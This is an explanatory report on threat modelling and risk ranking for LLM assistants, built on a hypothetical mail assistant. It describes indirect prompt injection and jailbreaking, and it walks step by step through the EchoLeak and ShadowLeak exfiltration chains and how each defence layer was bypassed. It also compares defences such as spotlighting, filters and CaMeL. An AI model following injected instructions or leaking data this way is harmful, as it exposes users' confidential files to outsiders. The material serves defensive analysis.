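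Suppose that stealing the password costs an attacker $500 and a bribe costs $20,000. The route through the assistant is the cheapest at $200, which pays for writing and testing the hidden instructions; the other four steps cost nothing. The maker then blocks attachments to anyone the user has never written to. The attacker now has to draw the user into a correspondence first, which costs another $400. This raises the cost of the route through the assistant to $600 and makes stealing the password the cheapest attack. Spending more on the assistant would do little to protect the file from this attacker until the employer also made passwords harder to steal.

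These costs are invented and describe an attack on one user. An attacker who wants files from thousands of users could reuse the same hidden text, which would make the assistant a more attractive route. A team can still use the tree to compare defences and correct its intuitions. Schneier observed that users of the encryption program PGP worried about the length of their keys, although an attacker could record what they typed much more easily than break even a short key.

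### Microsoft's adaptation for AI

Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, adapts threat modelling to AI. It keeps the basic method but broadens the range of assets and threats that teams should consider.

The list of assets now includes users' safety, their trust in the system, and the integrity of instructions and of an agent's actions. Suppose a supplier hides a line in an invoice that makes the mail assistant describe it as "already approved". No file leaks and nobody steals a password, so a team that listed only data and passwords as assets might have nowhere to record the problem. With the longer list, the team can record it as an attack on the integrity of the assistant's instructions. Microsoft also wants teams to decide which actions the system should never take. For example, the mail assistant could be barred from attaching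 files the user didn't ask for.

The guidance treats the whole process of assembling the prompt as a major security boundary. A prompt can end up including text without showing where it came from. For instance, the assistant might summarise a stranger's message on Monday, save the summary, and add it to a new prompt on Friday with nothing to show that a stranger wrote the original. Microsoft recommends marking outside text clearly, keeping it separate from the system's instructions, and giving the model as little access to tools as possible.

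Microsoft reports in its guidance that many teams have found failures to be more common in the gaps between components than at the most obvious boundaries. It gives no figures, but the idea is plausible and predates generative AI. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that threats often appear only when people join systems, because each part relied on assumptions that no longer hold.

Shostack, by contrast, argues that the larger the system a team examines, the smaller the share of its findings it can act on. A team that builds a phone app should therefore concentrate on the app, and ideally work with other teams on threats to the whole system. This is sensible advice for most software, but the mail assistant's most serious route to a leak passes through the mail server, the search tool, the prompt builder, the model and the sending tool, and three companies own parts of it. If each team examined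 only its own component, the route might not appear in anyone's threat model. Somebody at the assistant's maker needs to trace the whole route, even if separate teams handle everything else.

The biggest departure is that Microsoft wants teams to model accidents as well as attacks. It describes three common patterns: people may overestimate what the system can do, use it for something it wasn't designed for, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. These patterns resemble the questions in an impact assessment, and they address a weakness of STRIDE, which has no category for a user who believes a bad summary.

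Microsoft also says that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can remove risks completely, whereas for AI they should limit the damage when something goes wrong. This exaggerates the change, because in 2006 Hernan and colleagues already told teams to repeat the process until they were comfortable with any remaining threats, and admitted that nobody could prove a system secure.

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges that the extra defences have drawbacks. They make the product slower and more complicated, and people have to review logs and approve actions. If a new check adds half a second to each of the mail assistant's 200 million daily requests, users wait nearly 28,000 more hours a day in total. The maker might therefore reserve the slowest checks for requests that lead the assistant to send something.

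### A healthcare assistant with eight boundaries

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE to an assistant that uses patients' records to answer medical questions from patients and doctors. The system sends questions in languages other than English to an outside translation service, and it may also consult an outside medical knowledge base. A central program, the orchestrator, plans these steps and passes the results to the model.

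The paper's diagram has eight trust boundaries: around the user, the patient records, the outside services, the orchestrator, the model, the outside source of model updates, the software that installs those updates, and the logs. It also has 5 outside parties, 33 data flows, 7 processes and 4 data stores. The paper's version of the STRIDE table, which includes repudiation for data stores, gives as many as 167 combinations of element and threat category. To save space, the paper works through one element of each type, which covers 15 of those combinations. Analysing even a fairly simple assistant thoroughly is therefore a lot of work, which is one reason to concentrate on flows that cross a boundary.

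The boundaries helped Nagaraja and Bahsi find indirect routes of attack. For example, an attacker who tampers with the knowledge base can insert instructions that lead the model to give bad medical advice in response to a patient's innocent question. They also identified prompt injection as a threat in two places, between the user and the web application and in the model itself. A security team can address the first by filtering incoming text, while a data science team can address the second by training the model to resist injected instructions. These teams often work separately, so each needs to know what the other is doing.

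Two later papers turn the list into attack trees. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) separates what must already be true for an attack to work from what the attacker then does and the harm that results. This shows that hidden instructions and a poisoned knowledge base both depend on the system accepting outside content without cleaning it, so one defence can help against both. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) includes a simplified tree for leaked health records, in which the attacker first gains control of the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic. The equivalent step is easier with the mail assistant, because anyone who knows a user's address can put text where the model will read it.

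The 2025 analysis treats components inside a boundary as trusted and generally leaves them out. Hernan and colleagues would spend less effort on flows inside a boundary, but not ignore them. Such flows can still be risky in the mail assistant, because the messages that pass between its mail store and search tool include text written by strangers, even though both components are inside the employer's system.

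These papers demonstrate a method but don't test how well it works. Nagaraja and Bahsi did not attack a working system or compare their list with one from another method, and in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* they left validation by outside experts for later. Their results also depend on their assumptions. The 2025 paper leaves threats to the model's training data to contracts with its supplier. It also excludes overreliance, which is on a widely used list of threats to language model applications, and assumes that the model's outputs are trustworthy. That is a large assumption for an assistant that gives medical advice, although the paper is explicitly a security analysis.

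### Comparing the two reviews

Microsoft's impact assessment form has a row for each stakeholder, while a STRIDE analysis has entries for each component. The same person can therefore have different roles in the two documents. For example, a job applicant is one of the outsiders who might send a hostile message in the mail assistant's threat model, but someone who might lose the chance of a job in its impact assessment.

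Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to summarise forty CVs, one summary leaves out the applicant's main qualification, and the recruiter rejects that applicant. Nobody attacked the system, and every component stayed within its permissions, so STRIDE has no category for this harm. A team that followed Microsoft's 2026 guidance might record that recruiters rely too much on summaries, but the assets in that guidance mostly concern users and the business, not outsiders such as the applicant. Only the impact assessment would lead the team to consider what happens to the applicant.

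Other problems are visible only in the threat model. Suppose the sending tool accepts any request that carries the assistant's secret key, and a copy of the key is on a poorly protected test server. An attacker who finds the key can send mail as any of the 10 million users without using the model. An impact assessment might mention that users could be harmed if someone sent mail in their name, but assessors would have no reason to ask how the sending tool checks requests. The threat modeller asks because those requests cross a trust boundary, and can then require the tool to check each user's permission separately.

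Some problems belong in both the threat model and the impact assessment but can easily be left out of both. For example, an outsider's hidden instructions might lead the assistant to draft a plausible reply with a confidential file attached, and the user might approve the reply without reading it. The threat modellers may count the approval screen as a defence and leave the impact assessors to consider whether people read it. The assessors may have considered careless approval only in cases of honest mistakes, and left attacks by outsiders to the security team.

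Published methods contain both gaps. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude overreliance, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 defines foreseeable misuse in a way that leaves out attackers. A company could follow both and test whether its filters catch hidden instructions and whether users notice when a reply is going to the wrong Maria. It would still not know how often users notice an attachment that an attacker has made to look routine. It couldn't use the earlier guess that users catch two thirds of misdirected replies, because those replies are accidental and nobody has disguised them.

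Putting the two reviews in one document helps but may not be enough. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template* contains a map of effects on stakeholders and a catalogue of threats with their STRIDE categories. Each threat has an identification number that links it to defences and to evidence that they work. The stakeholder map has no such numbers, so a harm listed there can go without a defence or a test unless someone also enters it as a threat. The mail assistant's maker could enter the unread attachment in both places, give it a single owner, and test it by mixing malicious drafts with ordinary ones and counting how many of the malicious ones people approve.

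## Why text that acts as an instruction breaks the usual threat model

The malicious draft with a confidential file attached was the result of a message from a stranger. The mail assistant was only supposed to summarise the message, but it followed the instructions hidden inside. Programmers have dealt with similar confusion between data and commands for decades, and they have a reliable fix for the best-known case, SQL injection, but that fix does not work on language models.

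### Prompt injection, jailbreaking and SQL injection

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection direct when the user supplies the rogue instructions, and indirect when an attacker puts them in a web page, email or document that the model reads while doing something else. An employee who types instructions to override the mail assistant's ban on ranking job applicants is injecting directly. If an applicant hides text in a CV telling the assistant to recommend them, the injection is indirect and the recruiter who opens the CV is the victim.

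Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something that its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware. Moia and colleagues note that researchers often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, and the two overlap when the attacker is the user. But an indirect injection may ask for something ordinary, such as sending a contract to an outside address. Users often want this done, and the request is an attack only when it comes from someone else. A model that refused every harmful request could therefore still follow the injected instruction.

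SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a customer types as their name. An attacker can type SQL instead, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this attack, known as SQL injection, by using a parameterised query, in which they send the database a command with a blank in it and send the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as data, so nothing a customer types can become a command.

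In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He considers the comparison dangerous because security staff who know SQL injection may expect prompt injection to have a similar fix. A database query can include a blank whose contents are treated only as data, but a language model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, whether that text came from the product's developer, the user or a stranger.

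SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of break-ins to produce safer defaults. David C fears the same thing will happen as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

### Whether a boundary can exist inside a model

The case for treating language models differently has three steps:

1. A threat modeller places defences where untrusted data meets trusted code.
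2. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream.
3. Therefore nobody can draw a reliable boundary inside the model, and the defences have to surround it.

The first step is true but incomplete. Ordinary software checks data at the boundary, so a date field accepts only dates. The mail assistant's diagram has a boundary at the prompt builder, but it is hard to say what a check there should reject, because a message asking for a contract looks like any other office mail. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that developers cannot clean natural language as strictly as structured input. However, threat modellers have always combined input checks with limits on what each component can do, and those limits are still available as a defence against prompt injection.

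The second step describes how the models work, and Microsoft extends it to images and audio, which can also carry instructions. But a model may learn to tell instructions from data within one stream. Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the maker and the user, with widely varying results. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 test cases with hidden instructions on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5.

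Those low rates are an achievement, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect the particular attacks tested. They cite a large red-teaming study in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model. Even without adaptation, a test of this size cannot rule out a true rate of up to 0.4%. If one in 100,000 of the mail assistant's daily requests involved hidden instructions, it would face 2,000 attacks a day, and eight would succeed at that rate. An attacker who found wording that worked could send it to thousands of people.

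Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

The third step therefore holds in a weaker form. Developers of current models can make prompt injection rare, but they can't guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Nobody has shown that a future design could not do better.

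Whether rare failures are acceptable depends on the harm they could do. A user can put up with an occasional odd summary, but the leak of a merger plan could cost the company a great deal. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. The team should imagine giving the attacker direct control of every tool the model can use. An attacker who controlled the mail assistant's tools could search the user's files and send mail in the user's name. If the maker can't reduce that risk to a tolerable level, a language model may be the wrong technology.

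David C recommends safeguards that work outside the model and follow fixed rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar advice to companies that deploy agents. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends established controls in the surrounding infrastructure and leaves further work on injection itself to model developers.

### EchoLeak

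Defences around a model can fail too. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a way to bypass several layers of defences in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's work mail and files. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company that contained instructions for Copilot. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot put both in the same prompt and followed the email's instructions. It then wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included confidential details. The image loaded on the employee's screen without a click, and loading it sent the details to the attacker.

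Microsoft's prompt injection classifier missed the message because the instructions read like a request to a person. A second filter removed links from Copilot's answers, but not links written in a less common format. The browser blocked images from unapproved addresses, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere. The attacker could reach anything Copilot retrieved for that employee, including mail and files.

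Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Customers did not have to act, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on them. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips this kind of link and embedded images from content that comes from outside, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompts. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

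Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a working product seems too strong. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product, found in February 2024, that also combined a hostile email, an automatic search of the inbox and a web address containing the stolen data. The earlier flaw, which Microsoft fixed that July, required the user to click a link, while EchoLeak did not. A similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, called ShadowLeak, let a hostile email extract data from a connected Gmail account. The data left from the agent's own servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of the leak.

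With hindsight, it is possible to estimate which steps of EchoLeak an ordinary STRIDE analysis would have found:

| Step | Usual question | Would the analysis find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message enters the prompt | Did someone fake the sender or alter the message? | Probably not, because both were genuine |
| Copilot retrieves confidential material | May this user open it? | Probably not, because the user had permission |
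| The answer loads an outside image | Can data leak through this flow? | Yes, as information disclosure |
| A Teams service passes on the request | Can data leak through this service? | Only if the diagram includes the service |
| The answer does not mention the message | Can anyone trace what happened? | Yes, as repudiation |

An analyst who draws the model as a process can find the first two steps under tampering. Microsoft evidently knew about the first step, since it had built a classifier for it, and it also had defences against leaks through links and images. The attack worked because each defence had an exception. An attack tree with all the steps under one AND node would have given testers a complete route to try.

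### Marking untrusted text

One response is to help the model distinguish untrusted text from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a 2024 paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes three ways to do this. Developers can put markers around outside text, insert a marker throughout it, or encode it. The researchers found that this technique, called spotlighting, significantly reduced successful attacks. It takes little effort to add because it leaves the model unchanged.

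Google tried spotlighting on email for its Gemini models. Its team inserted a special token after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body, and warned the model about text marked this way. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly because the markers broke up the words that trigger an attack. If so, the model had not really learned to treat the text as untrusted. The team expected the defence to work poorly in some languages, so the mail assistant's maker would have to test it separately in each language the assistant supports.

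More recent results are discouraging. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against adaptive attacks, in which a second model rewrites the hidden instructions over six rounds, given only how often each version worked. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of these attacks from 52.4% to 46.8% on GPT-4o-mini, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose slightly, from 34.7% to 36.2%.

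PIGuard, one of the filters that try to detect hidden instructions, stopped every attack in a fixed set, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini got through. It also removed so much harmless text that the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 66.7% to 43.9%. A maker that tested PIGuard only on the fixed set would have seen it stop every attack and thought the product was safer than it was.

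### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, places the trust boundary outside the model. A planner model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and in what order. A second model reads the outside text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check each action against security rules.

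Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to summarise Ana's latest message and send the summary to Ben. The planner writes a program with three steps: find the message, have the second model summarise it, and send the summary to Ben. If the message contains instructions to send a contract to a competitor, the planner never receives them, and the program has no step that would carry them out.

The data can still do harm within the plan. If the user asks the assistant to send a file to the address in Ana's message, whoever wrote the message chooses the recipient. A security rule could block addresses that come from outside text, but someone has to write that rule and decide on exceptions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises CaMeL for using a restricted form of Python, because the language makes it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

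Attacks rarely succeed against CaMeL, but it makes agents less useful. In tests by Ma and colleagues, at most 1.8% of attacks worked on any model using CaMeL, but the models completed only 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without it.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent in a group its own CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, even without additional security rules. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. But the strongest models also benefited least from the protection, since they already resisted nearly all the attacks in the test.

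A loss of 13.4 points would mean almost 27 million more failed requests a day for the mail assistant if every request were as hard as the test tasks. Most requests are easier than that, and summarising one message needs little planning. The maker could use CaMeL only for requests that end in an action, where a guarantee matters more.

The attacks that still worked did so because agents mixed instructions and data in their messages to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained hidden instructions. The coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as the user's words and also emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped all such attacks by making agents pass instructions and data separately. This is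 very close to a parameterised query, with software around the models enforcing the separation.

Some requests don't fit this design. "Do whatever Ana asks in her message" leaves the choice of actions to Ana, so the planner can't write the steps without reading her message. Ma and colleagues found that such requests were also the most dangerous. In their coding, shopping and everyday tasks, adaptive attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 82% of the time when the user left the action open, compared with 26% when the user specified everything.

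Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are another difficult case, because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan with many branches in advance. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still make the agents follow a harmful branch, for instance with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

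### Giving up one capability

A simpler approach is to avoid dangerous combinations of features. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to find private data and send it out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. An unsupervised agent may have no more than two of three abilities within one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The third ability is broader than Willison's version, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete files rather than steal them.

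The mail assistant has all three properties, since it reads mail from strangers, searches private files and sends replies. Its maker could comply in one of these ways:

- let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which would end summaries of messages from new customers;
- cut off its access to private data, which would end file search and most uses of the mailbox;
- let it send only to trusted recipients or after the user has approved the draft, which would end automatic replies to strangers.

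The maker would probably choose the last option. Users could no longer type "answer all of these for me" and walk away. If a fifth of the 10 million daily replies are currently sent that way, and each would take five seconds to approve, users would spend nearly 2,800 hours a day approving them. The approval screen would also become the main defence against a leak, and Meta acknowledges that people may approve things blindly.

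EchoLeak also shows that a team applying the rule can overlook a way for its product to communicate externally. Copilot could send data out by loading an image, but a team might have missed this because Copilot could not send mail on its own. Before relying on the rule, the mail assistant's maker has to list every route by which data can leave, including images and links in summaries.

David C describes a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger can't search the user's files, so the assistant couldn't search them while handling a stranger's message. This rule doesn't depend on anyone reading an approval screen carefully. But the assistant could no longer look up the contract to answer a customer's question, and that may be the main reason people want an assistant.

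Meta allows an agent to change its permissions during a session, so the assistant could send replies without approval as long as it had read only text by the user and trusted colleagues. Once it opened anything by an outsider, every later reply in that session would need approval. The software would have to record who wrote each message and file, and keep that record when the assistant saved a summary for later.

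These restrictions do not make the summary itself trustworthy. CaMeL's second model can still be fooled into writing a false summary, and Meta says its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers. The supplier who hides "already approved" in an invoice could still succeed, because the user might pay the invoice through a bank's website, which the assistant's maker does not control.

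## How risks are ranked

The mail assistant's maker will probably find more risks before release than it can deal with. The assistant could leak a file, send a message to the wrong Maria or repeat a false claim from an invoice, and someone has to decide which risk to work on first.

Teams usually rank risks by severity, likelihood and exposure. Severity, or impact, is how much harm one failure does. Likelihood is the chance of a failure at each opportunity, and exposure is the number of opportunities, such as requests in a day. Multiplying all three gives the expected harm:

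expected harm per day = opportunities per day × likelihood of failure at each opportunity × harm per failure

Suppose the assistant writes 100 million summaries a day and gives the wrong day for a meeting in one of every 10,000. That makes 10,000 errors a day, and if each wastes $5 of someone's time, the expected harm is $50,000 a day. Suppose it also sends 10 million replies a day and mistakenly attaches a confidential file to one in a million, at an average cost of $10,000. That makes ten leaks and $100,000 of expected harm a day, so leaks rank higher even though wrong days are a thousand times more common.

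### Risk matrices and their critics

Teams rarely have such numbers before release. Many use a risk matrix instead, a grid with words for likelihood on one side and words for severity on the other:

| | Minor | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | Medium | High | High |
| **Occasional** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Rare** | Low | Low | Medium |

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) says these grids are popular because they are simple, use traffic-light colours and need little or no data. But a grid of words only approximates the formula, because words rank risks without showing how far apart they are. "Severe" might cover both a leaked price list that costs $10,000 and a leaked merger plan that costs $50 million. If both leaks are rare, they land in the same cell, even though one does 5,000 times as much harm.

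*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of risk matrices and finds that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. They can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random when the worst failures tend to be the rarest, which is common because people usually work hardest to prevent the worst failures.

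*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example of a grid with two levels of frequency and two of severity. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is rated low because both values are low. A risk with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 is rated medium because its severity is high. Multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.14 for the first risk and 0.035 for the second, so the risk rated low is four times as large. In this example, every comparison between a low and a medium risk is wrong, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right on average.

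Moia and colleagues got a similar reversal when they scored threats to language models using a method from OWASP. The method scores each threat from 0 to 9 for likelihood and for impact, sorts both scores into low, medium or high, and takes the final label from a grid. One threat scored 5.75 on both and was labelled medium, with a product of 33. Another scored 6.5 for likelihood and 3.75 for impact and was labelled high, although its product was 24. The high band starts at 6, so the first threat missed it by a quarter of a point on each score.

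Vatanpour and colleagues also tested Cox's criticism on real data, using 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were indeed rarer. The matrix still put the risks in the right order, although its "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. It put risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that a matrix can start a useful discussion about priorities, but should inform decisions rather than drive them.

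Their data also show how much the formula's ranking depends on the severity scores chosen. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, which they put in the category for minimal injuries, a severity of 10. About 30% of donors had TT virus, compared with one in a million for HIV, so the formula makes TT virus a risk 30 times as large. If they had given HIV a severity of 10 million, HIV would have ranked higher. Measuring infections more accurately would not settle which severity score is right.

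One partial remedy is a grid whose steps each represent a tenfold increase, which separates the large risks better. Another is to give each category a number and multiply the numbers to decide where a risk belongs, as a water safety programme in Alberta does. This should prevent most reversals, but someone still has to choose the numbers. It also doesn't give a matrix a way to add up many low risks, a limitation noted in the international standard on risk assessment. The mail assistant could have fifty ways to leak a file, all rated low, and still have a high chance of leaking one.

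### Microsoft's impact-first rule

Microsoft argues in its 2026 threat modelling guidance that multiplying impact by likelihood "doesn't work for massively scaled systems". Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. The low likelihood gives teams false comfort, and they come under pressure to dismiss severe risks as unlikely.

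Microsoft wants teams to rank risks by impact and use likelihood to decide how to respond. Teams should attend to severe risks even if they are rare. People can review each case when a severe failure is rare, but frequent failures need automated controls. Every threat should have a response plan.

The mail assistant handles 200 million requests a day, so a failure with a likelihood of one in a million per request happens 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. This is a good reason not to ignore the failure, but it doesn't show that multiplication is wrong, only that the likelihood must be multiplied by the right exposure, which here is the number of requests. A team that misread the likelihood as one in a million per day would expect a failure every 2,700 years instead of about every seven minutes.

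Leaving out exposure can make a whole list of risks look harmless, and it can change their order when exposures differ. For example, a failure in one of every 100,000 sent replies looks ten times as likely as a failure in one of every million requests. But the assistant receives 200 million requests a day and sends only 10 million replies, so the failure in requests happens 200 times a day and the failure in replies 100 times.

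Microsoft's rule does protect teams from this error, since nobody can dismiss a severe risk by calling it rare. A sounder argument for putting severity first is that a small company might not survive a $50 million leak, even though the formula treats it as equal to ten million losses of $5 each.

However, a team that always deals with severe risks first might never get to the wrong meeting days in the earlier example, which waste more than $18 million a year. The rule also doesn't rank the severe risks themselves, and an assistant with access to everyone's mail will have many of them.

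To choose a response, teams need to know how many failures to expect per day, as well as the rate per request. A small group of reviewers could look at 200 cases a day. If a product handled 200 million requests a day and failed once in a thousand, there would be 200,000 cases a day, which only software could review. Even when failures are rare, a review after the event can't recall a file that the assistant has already sent.

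### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

A better reason to distrust multiplication is that the likelihood may be little more than a guess. Canada's blood services had years of records, but a new product has none, and measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate would take millions of test requests. Multiplying guesses also compounds their errors. If three of the guesses behind the earlier estimate of 730 misdirected disclosures a year were each three times too low, the true figure would be 27 times higher, or nearly 20,000.

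Attacks are even harder to estimate because attackers adapt, as the tests of PIGuard showed. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that defences worked less well than earlier studies had reported.

An attacker can also keep trying. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one success, which takes about 1/*p* attempts if each works with probability *p*. If hidden instructions get past the mail assistant 0.4% of the time, an attacker needs 250 messages on average, which cost almost nothing to send. The likelihood of a successful attack therefore depends on what it costs and how much the attacker will spend. The maker can raise the cost, for example by blocking a sender after ten suspicious messages, but an attacker who wants the file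 badly enough may still pay it.

Microsoft's rule suits severe attacks better than ordinary accidents. For an attack, the maker can ask how much damage an attacker could do and how much the attempt would cost. The maker can measure how often an accident, such as choosing the wrong contact, happens in tests and multiply that rate by the exposure.

### Severity scales for AI

Security teams also need to rank flaws reported after release. Many use published scales so that two people rating the same flaw are more likely to agree. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) extended its "bug bar", a guide to how serious different types of flaw are, to cover AI.

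Microsoft's bug bar rates prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and as Important if the user has to click something. EchoLeak, which sent data out without a click, is therefore Critical, while the earlier Copilot flaw that needed a click would be Important. The victim could lose the same file in both cases, so the severity rating partly measures how easy the attack is.

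The bug bar also covers attacks on the model itself. Stealing a confidential model is Critical, and reconstructing a confidential record from its training data is Important. Getting a product to reveal its system prompt, the maker's standing instructions to the model, does not count as a vulnerability.

Microsoft's bug bar has no severity ratings for harmful content. Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, under headings such as self-harm, hate speech and fairness. Worse summaries in Portuguese could count as a fairness problem, but the bug bar can't be used to compare them with a leak. A company that used only the bug bar would leave much of its impact assessment unranked.

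The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), used across the software industry, gives flaws a score of up to 10. In version 3.1, part of the score measures exploitability, which depends on where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to take some action for it to work. The rest reflects the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

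Suppose an attack on the mail assistant works over the internet, is simple, needs no action by the user and exposes confidential files. The impact part is then 3.60, and the total depends on the privileges the attacker needs:

| Privileges needed | Exploitability | Total, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| None: anyone can send the hostile message | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Low: the attacker needs an ordinary staff account | 2.84 | 6.5 |
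| High: the attacker needs an administrator's account | 1.23 | 4.9 |

If the assistant could at first read only colleagues' messages, and its maker then let it read outside mail, the score would rise from 6.5 to 7.5 because far more people could try to steal the files, even though the files would be no more valuable. Moia and colleagues scored the threat of someone impersonating a user at 6.4 for a model on a remote server and 5.0 for a chatbot on the user's own device, because an attacker would first have to get hold of the device.

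CVSS is less good at distinguishing between threats specific to language models. Moia and colleagues gave many different jailbreaks the same score, 7.6. They also note that CVSS does not account for whether anyone can trace an attack afterwards. This matters for agents. In an example from OWASP, a hostile email makes an agent reply with sensitive information and then delete the email. OWASP is developing a separate scoring system for agents and announced version 0.8 in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

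A score can also go out of date. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks has five levels, each several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Today it would get the lowest level, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

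### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree is an attack tree that also shows which defences make each step harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi built such trees for their healthcare assistant and tried to score them. For each step, they looked for a similar published software flaw and reused its CVSS exploitability score. They took the highest score where the attacker can choose between steps, because the attacker will choose the easiest, and the lowest where every step is needed, because the hardest step limits the whole attack. They accounted for impact only at the attacker's goal.

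In one path, an attacker uses prompt injection to interfere with medical care. The attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model, which the tree allows in five ways. Taking over a user's computer is the easiest, at 3.89, and using a stolen access key is the hardest, at 2.07. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the path with different defences. The totals below add the same impact of 3.60 to each result:

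| Defences | Exploitability of the path | Total, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Guardrails against injected instructions | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Stronger protection for all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Both, plus human approval of important actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The paper rates human approval as one of the most expensive defences. It does not lower the score once all five entry points are well protected, but the paper still considers it a useful last resort.

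Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to approximate likelihood, but it measures how hard an attack is, not how often anyone will try it or succeed, so none of these numbers is a probability. They took the scores from flaws in other software, and sometimes chose a flaw by analogy because no close match existed. Most paths without defences scored about 7.5, and they recommend using the numbers mainly to compare defences.

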